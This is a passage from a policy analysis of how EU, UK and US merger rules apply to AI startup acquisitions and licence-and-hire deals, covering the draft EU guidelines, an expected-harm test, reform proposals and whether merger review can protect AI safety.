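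Lawyers disagree about how the draft treats gatekeepers. The Wolters Kluwer article concludes that gatekeepers lose only this exception and could still use the shield if they met the ordinary conditions. Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues (2026) write in *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* that gatekeepers can't use the shield at all. The first reports of the final guidelines don't show which version the Commission adopted, or whether it changed the rule.

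The difference may not matter much for Google or Microsoft in markets where their shares are above 40 percent. But it could matter in newer markets, where a gatekeeper may have a small share and several strong competitors.

The exception has a bigger gap in its treatment of Nvidia. A hypothetical Nvidia purchase of the open-weight developer Reflection AI might qualify if the Commission looked only at AI models, because Nvidia is neither a gatekeeper nor the largest supplier of models. It should not qualify if the Commission also considered chips, because Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that model developers need.

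The shield also depends on how many competing research projects there are, regardless of how much they differ. Suppose a company with its own AI research wanted to buy Safe Superintelligence, and the Commission accepted that a startup valued at $32 billion was a small innovator. Three other strong laboratories might be enough for the deal to qualify for the shield, even if they all used the same approach to safety and Safe Superintelligence was trying a different one.

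### How the guidelines treat lost innovation

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), are the first in which it explains how it will assess killer acquisitions. The assessment focuses on current rivalry in research rather than predicting a particular future product. A merger can be harmful if it removes a reason to start or continue research that would have taken customers from the other merging company, or if it reduces the industry's overall ability to innovate.

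This would help in AI, because nobody can say what a startup would have released three years later. The Commission could compare the two companies' research projects and count the other companies with similar abilities. The buyer could reply that ending duplicate work would free researchers for more promising projects, and the Commission would have to weigh that claim.

The draft also covers "entrenchment", in which a dominant company acquires something, such as scarce data or a team with unusual skills, that makes it harder for others to enter or grow in its market. Entrenchment probably fits AI better than the killer acquisition theory does, because buyers have mostly absorbed startups' staff and technology instead of shelving them.

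Three other parts of the draft are relevant to AI deals:

- The Commission can object if a merger leaves workers with too few employers to choose from, particularly if the companies rely on specialized staff. This matches the theory that a company may buy a startup to avoid competing with it for workers, but an authority would struggle to prove it for researchers with several offers.
- When a company makes a new purchase, the Commission can take account of its minority stakes in competitors. It will generally ignore stakes below 5 percent that carry no special rights.
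- The Commission can also consider licences and cooperation agreements between a merging company and its competitors, and may add their market shares together if these links remove most of the competition between them.

The second and third points could become important if Google or Amazon bought another AI developer, since both own part of Anthropic and supply its computing power. But they only help the Commission assess a merger it is already reviewing, and don't let it examine a minority stake by itself.

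The guidelines have critics on both sides. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that many of the draft's theories depend on debatable predictions about distant markets, and that the evidence on killer acquisitions is thin and specific to certain industries. This is largely true for AI. But an authority that ignores future competition also relies on a prediction that the startup won't become an important competitor.

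Barbini and Renié (2026), in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, argue from the consumer side that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised companies' markups. The Commission approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years. That figure doesn't by itself show leniency, because most mergers are harmless and companies tend not to propose mergers they expect to fail review.

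Making startup acquisitions harder for every gatekeeper might protect whichever company already leads the market, according to the Wolters Kluwer article. Large platforms often compete by entering each other's markets, and buying a startup can be the quickest way in. Amazon's deal with Adept, for example, was probably an attempt to catch up, and blocking it might have helped OpenAI and Google.

*Winning the Next Round* (Maggiolino, 2026) argues that merger law shouldn't try to spread abilities evenly between companies, as a salary cap does between basketball teams. Skilled people can be more inventive together, so concentrating them in one company should count against a merger only if it weakens competition to innovate. This seems right for ordinary products, but it also means that a merger authority would have no reason to act against a merger between two laboratories that didn't compete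 but had been usefully checking each other's safety research.

### How likely does harm have to be?

Suppose an acquisition is certain to bring the public $1 billion in benefits, because the buyer can improve the startup's product. There is also a 10 percent chance that the startup would have become a major competitor, in which case the acquisition would cost the public $50 billion. An authority that must show that harm is more likely than not has to clear the deal, because the chance of harm is only 10 percent.

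An expected-harm test multiplies the size of the harm by its probability. The authority blocks the deal if

*p* × *H* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is its size and *G* is the certain gain. Here the expected harm is 0.1 × $50 billion, or $5 billion, so the authority blocks the deal. It would do so at any probability above 2 percent.

In 2019 a panel led by the economist Jason Furman recommended a test of this kind to the UK government, which hasn't adopted it. The EU's highest court confirmed in 2023 that the Commission has to show that harm is more likely than not.

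The main objection is that the expected-harm test would stop many harmless deals. If an authority blocked 100 purchases like the one in the example, about 90 of the startups would never have become major competitors. On these numbers, the public would still be better off by $4 billion per blocked deal, because it would lose $100 billion in guaranteed gains but avoid $500 billion in expected harm.

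But that calculation leaves out the startups people wouldn't found if a profitable sale became less likely. The test would do more harm than good if each blocked deal also deterred startups worth more than $4 billion to the public. We don't know how large this effect would be. Many startups depend on a possible sale, but some could still sell to a smaller company or list their shares.

The result also depends heavily on the probability. If the startup had a 1 percent chance of becoming a major competitor, the expected harm would be $0.5 billion and the authority should clear the deal. But a 1 percent chance is hard to tell from a 10 percent one, especially for a company that hasn't released a product. The buyer's economists would argue for the lower figure and the authority's for the higher one, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them.

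A less drastic option is to make some buyers prove that their deals are safe for competition. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to do this in 2021 and again in 2025, but Congress hasn't passed it. It would prohibit mergers that create "an appreciable risk" of materially lessening competition, and dominant buyers would have to show that their deals don't create that risk. The bill would still apply to purchases of stock and assets, so it wouldn't by itself settle whether hiring a team counts as one.

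The EU's focus on present rivalry may have some of the same effect without changing the standard of proof. Even if a startup's research is very unlikely to lead to a successful product, it may be fairly certain that a merger would end competition between that research and the buyer's. The Commission would then have to show that losing that competition was significant, which is easier than showing that the product would have succeeded.

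*The Innovation Clawback* (Jenny, 2026) proposes letting an authority approve an otherwise harmful merger if the companies make a well-supported case that it would lead to innovation and accept part of the risk that it won't. The threat of having to pay later would discourage exaggerated promises. Some health systems have similar arrangements with drug companies.

In AI, though, it would be hard to tell whether the merger had caused an improvement, because nearly every developer's models improve each year anyway. A payment also wouldn't bring back the startup. The proposal would work best for specific promises, such as releasing a model with certain abilities by a set date, and even then the buyer might have released it without the merger.

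### Inflection, Groq and Hugging Face under the reforms

| Reform | Status in December 2026 | Inflection | Groq | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report licence-and-hire deals | FTC studying the issue | US review before the team moved | US review before the team moved | No change, as it is a full purchase |
| Longer HSR form | Struck down; appeal pending in March 2026 | No effect without a duty to file | No effect without a duty to file | More information at the start |
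| Call-in powers in EU countries | Adopted in some countries | Could have kept the EU case alive | Could have led to an EU review | Could lead to an EU review |
| UK test for large buyers | Adopted | Simpler route to the same review | Review possible if Groq had UK business | Review possible |
| New EU guidelines | Adopted | No new power to review | No new power to review | Would apply to a notification from January 2027 |
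| Expected-harm test | Advocated | Might be blocked, depending on the odds | Easier to block | Stronger case for conditions |

A duty to report would have made the most difference for Groq, because the Department of Justice could have carried out its inquiry while Groq still had its founder and most of its engineers.

Better access probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for Inflection, since the CMA could have intervened but chose to clear the deal. Under an expected-harm test, someone might have argued that even a small chance of another frontier developer was worth protecting, but any estimate of that chance would have been close to a guess.

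The new EU guidelines are most relevant to Hugging Face. Nvidia's share of the chip market should rule out the shield. The main worry is well described as entrenchment, and the Commission could ask whether owning the platform would help Nvidia protect its position in chips, even though Hugging Face makes none. The draft gives hardware and software that work together as an example of closely related markets.

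Under the draft's guidance on network effects, an acquisition of Hugging Face raises concern because developers want to publish where the users are, but the concern is weaker because they can also post the same model on several sites. The Commission would first need jurisdiction. Hugging Face may have too little European revenue for an automatic review, so a country that could review the deal under its own rules might have to refer it to the Commission.

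### Can merger review protect safety?

Siegel Singh (2026) argues that when regulators don't examine licence-and-hire deals, the market ends up with less diverse technology, which holds back AI research and reduces safety. The article, *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization. Siegel Singh doesn't propose a particular change in the law, but calls for a broader debate about how the deals affect innovation.

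The argument leaves out important steps. Examining a deal preserves variety only if the authority blocks it or sets useful conditions, and the CMA did neither with Inflection. Variety in products also isn't the same as variety in safety methods. Siegel Singh's main example is Scale, which wasn't known for an unusual approach to safety.

Siegel Singh's argument about employees is more convincing. In an ordinary sale, everyone with shares can profit, and some early employees use the money to start new companies. Licence-and-hire deals often leave most staff with much less. If buyers had to report both kinds of deal, they would have less reason to avoid full purchases, and more employees might share in the proceeds. But a large company would still absorb the startup, so this would help safety only if the employees' next companies tried something new.

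Merger authorities have powers that could help, such as demanding internal documents, keeping two companies separate during a review and attaching conditions to a deal. They could require Nvidia to give researchers and rival chipmakers equal access to models on Hugging Face, or require the owner of a testing tool such as Promptfoo to keep supporting competitors' models. Both conditions would protect competition and help people who study safety.

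Competition authorities would find it much harder to justify a condition that only protected safety, such as a minimum budget for research on controlling advanced AI. They would have to show that the merger reduced competition on safety and that the condition would restore it. Someone would then have to check for years whether the company was spending the money on useful research, which the authorities aren't trained to do.

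Changing the law to let authorities consider safety separately might backfire. Two leading developers could argue that they should be allowed to merge because they would then race less. Some of the race models support this argument, but evidence from hospitals suggests that competition can make providers more careful. An authority would have no reliable way to tell which applied to a given merger, and the companies would know far more about their own safety work than the authority did.

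Governments can also intervene in deals on public-interest grounds. The new EU guidelines explain when member states may act to protect legitimate interests such as public security, even if a merger doesn't harm competition. Baeten and colleagues note that under the draft a country can't use this power as a pretext for industrial policy. In Britain, buyers of large stakes in some AI companies must notify the government, which can block a deal on national security grounds. These powers are better suited to keeping a dangerous model from a hostile buyer than to deciding how many safety methods the industry needs.

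Merger review also doesn't cover a developer that cuts back its safety work without a merger, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its team for controlling very capable AI. A requirement for outside safety testing could apply to every frontier developer, whoever owned it. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for an independent clearinghouse that would accredit AI evaluators, help fund them and match auditors with companies, so that a developer couldn't just hire the most lenient one.
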